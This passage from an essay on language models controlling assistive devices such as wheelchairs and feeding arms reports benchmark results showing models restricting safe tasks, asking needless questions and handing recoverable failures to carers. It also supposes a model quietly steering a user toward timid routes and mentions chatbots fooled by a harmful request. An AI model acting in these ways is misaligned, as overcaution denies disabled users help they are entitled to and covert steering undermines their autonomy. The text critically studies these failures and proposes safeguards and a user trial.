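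Their example of the second skill is a humanoid robot that stops when somebody comes close and resumes when the area is clear. This rule suits a robot tidying a room, but it would prevent a feeding arm from working, because the arm has to come close to its user. An assistive device has to treat closeness to its user as normal and closeness to other people as a reason for care. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written about earlier models, warns that the stopping behavior is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

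### Too careful to help

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested much more recent models than Azeem and colleagues did. The test has 1,092 tasks based on single images and 540 based on sequences of images, set in homes, workplaces, clinics and public places. For each task, the model must choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a human.

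To get the whole decision right, a model has to choose the correct type of response, identify the risk and propose a workable action. Another language model marked the answers, and in a sample its marks matched those of human experts about 93% of the time. The table gives results for two of the best models, first for single images and then for sequences.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
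| Went ahead with a harmful request | 0%, 0% | 0.4%, 1.3% |
| Went ahead when some safeguard was necessary | 4.6%, 3.4% | 6.5%, 7.0% |
| Restricted a task that was safe | 49.2%, 42.1% | 41.7%, 26.3% |
| Got the whole decision right | 56.1%, 61.5% | 55.8%, 57.2% |

These models almost never went ahead with a harmful request. Their most common fault was restricting safe ones. Cui and colleagues count needless questions and precautions as restrictions, along with refusals. One extra question is a small nuisance, but a device that asks it every time a user wants to go into her own garden treats her much as the institutions Perske criticised treated their residents.

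Claude Opus 5.5 also handed 22.2% of recoverable failures to a human. In a factory, this might delay work by a minute, but someone who lives alone and has dropped her spoon might wait until the evening for a carer to pick it up.

Safety training can make this worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples, and the share of whole decisions it got right on the sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%. But the share of failures it handed over when it could have recovered from them also rose, from 7.1% to 55.6%, and a manufacturer that looked only at the overall score would miss this.

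The pictures came from a video generator because staging real accidents would have been dangerous. No robot carried out the decisions, and the tasks are not a sample of what disabled people ask for. The results therefore show which kinds of mistakes to look for in an assistive device, but not how often a user would encounter them.

### When the harm is not a collision

Fixed limits on a model work well against dangerous movements. If the model commands a wheelchair to drive through a wall, the safety filter stops the chair, whatever the reason for the command. But the filter does nothing if the model refuses to take the user out because it rates the pavement as too icy, since a stationary chair won't run into anything. The filter also does nothing if the model stops a robotic arm from feeding someone because it estimates that she has had enough, or if it slowly drives her wheelchair into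 a corner without touching anything.

Programs that block unsafe actions have a related weakness even when the danger is physical. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that they stop the task along with the hazard. They also struggle when the instruction is harmless but the risk develops in the surroundings. A robot told to warm some soup may need to move a cloth away from the hob, but a program that can only block actions will stop the robot from warming the soup instead of having it move the cloth.

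Designers can add fixed rules about help as well as movement:

- The model can never disable the joystick or the call button.
- The robot leaves a mobility aid within its user's reach unless she has told it to move it.
- If the device has not started on a request within 30 seconds, it gives the reason and offers her manual control.

A simple program can enforce all three. The second would have blocked the request that fooled the four chatbots, if the robot could recognise the wheelchair and tell who was speaking. Rules like these are closer to SLEEC rules than to a safety filter, and they protect a user from a model that is too cautious or too compliant.

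Language models help least where the user has no other way to control the device. Someone who can steer her wheelchair with a joystick can ignore a model that refuses to take her out. If she can only speak, and the model interprets everything she says, she cannot override its refusal. She needs a separate program that recognises a few words, such as "stop", "go" and "call", without passing them through the model.

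Other harms are too gradual for any such rule to prevent. A model might always suggest the less adventurous of two permitted routes and give a sensible reason each time. After a year, its user might be going out much less, even though the model had never refused a request. Only someone who compared her outings over many months would notice, and even they would struggle to separate the model's influence from changes in her wishes or health.

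### A trial with people who use the devices

None of the tests described so far put a current model in charge of a device that a disabled person was using. *AI That Moves With You* (2026) reviews research on such models in technology for people with mobility impairments, a term it uses broadly to include blindness and deafness. But it covers publications only up to May 2025, before the models that Cui and colleagues found most capable. General-purpose robots lag behind the models, and The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that these robots are far from ready for the home.

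A useful trial could begin with feeding arms and wheelchairs, and leave out exoskeletons until the risks were better known. Fifty people would each use three versions of their device at home for 30 days apiece, in random order:

1. The user changes settings through a menu, and no language model takes part.
2. A language model turns what she says into a proposed setting or action, and she confirms it.
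3. The language model acts on its own interpretation, within the same limits.

All three versions would have identical fast controllers, manual controls and rules about help. The manufacturer would have to keep the same model throughout. Some participants should have speech that is hard to understand, because they may gain the most from a model that interprets them well and suffer the most from one that doesn't.

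Each evening, users would mark which requests the device had carried out as they wished and which it had refused, delayed or changed without good reason. A panel including disabled people would judge a sample of the recordings without knowing which version had produced them. Researchers would also count injuries, calls to carers and trips outside. In separate supervised sessions, an actor could ask the device to act against the user's interests, such as by putting her wheelchair out of reach.

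If the second version carried out more wishes than the menu without causing more harm, that would justify using language models as interpreters. Letting them decide would be justified only if the third version did better than the second, saving users enough trouble to make up for the times it acted on a wish they didn't have.

Even a good result would not rule out rare disasters. If each person made 20 requests a day, each version would handle 30,000 in total. If none of the model's decisions caused serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000 requests, or about one every 500 days for each user. The fixed limits would therefore have to stay in place however well the model performed.
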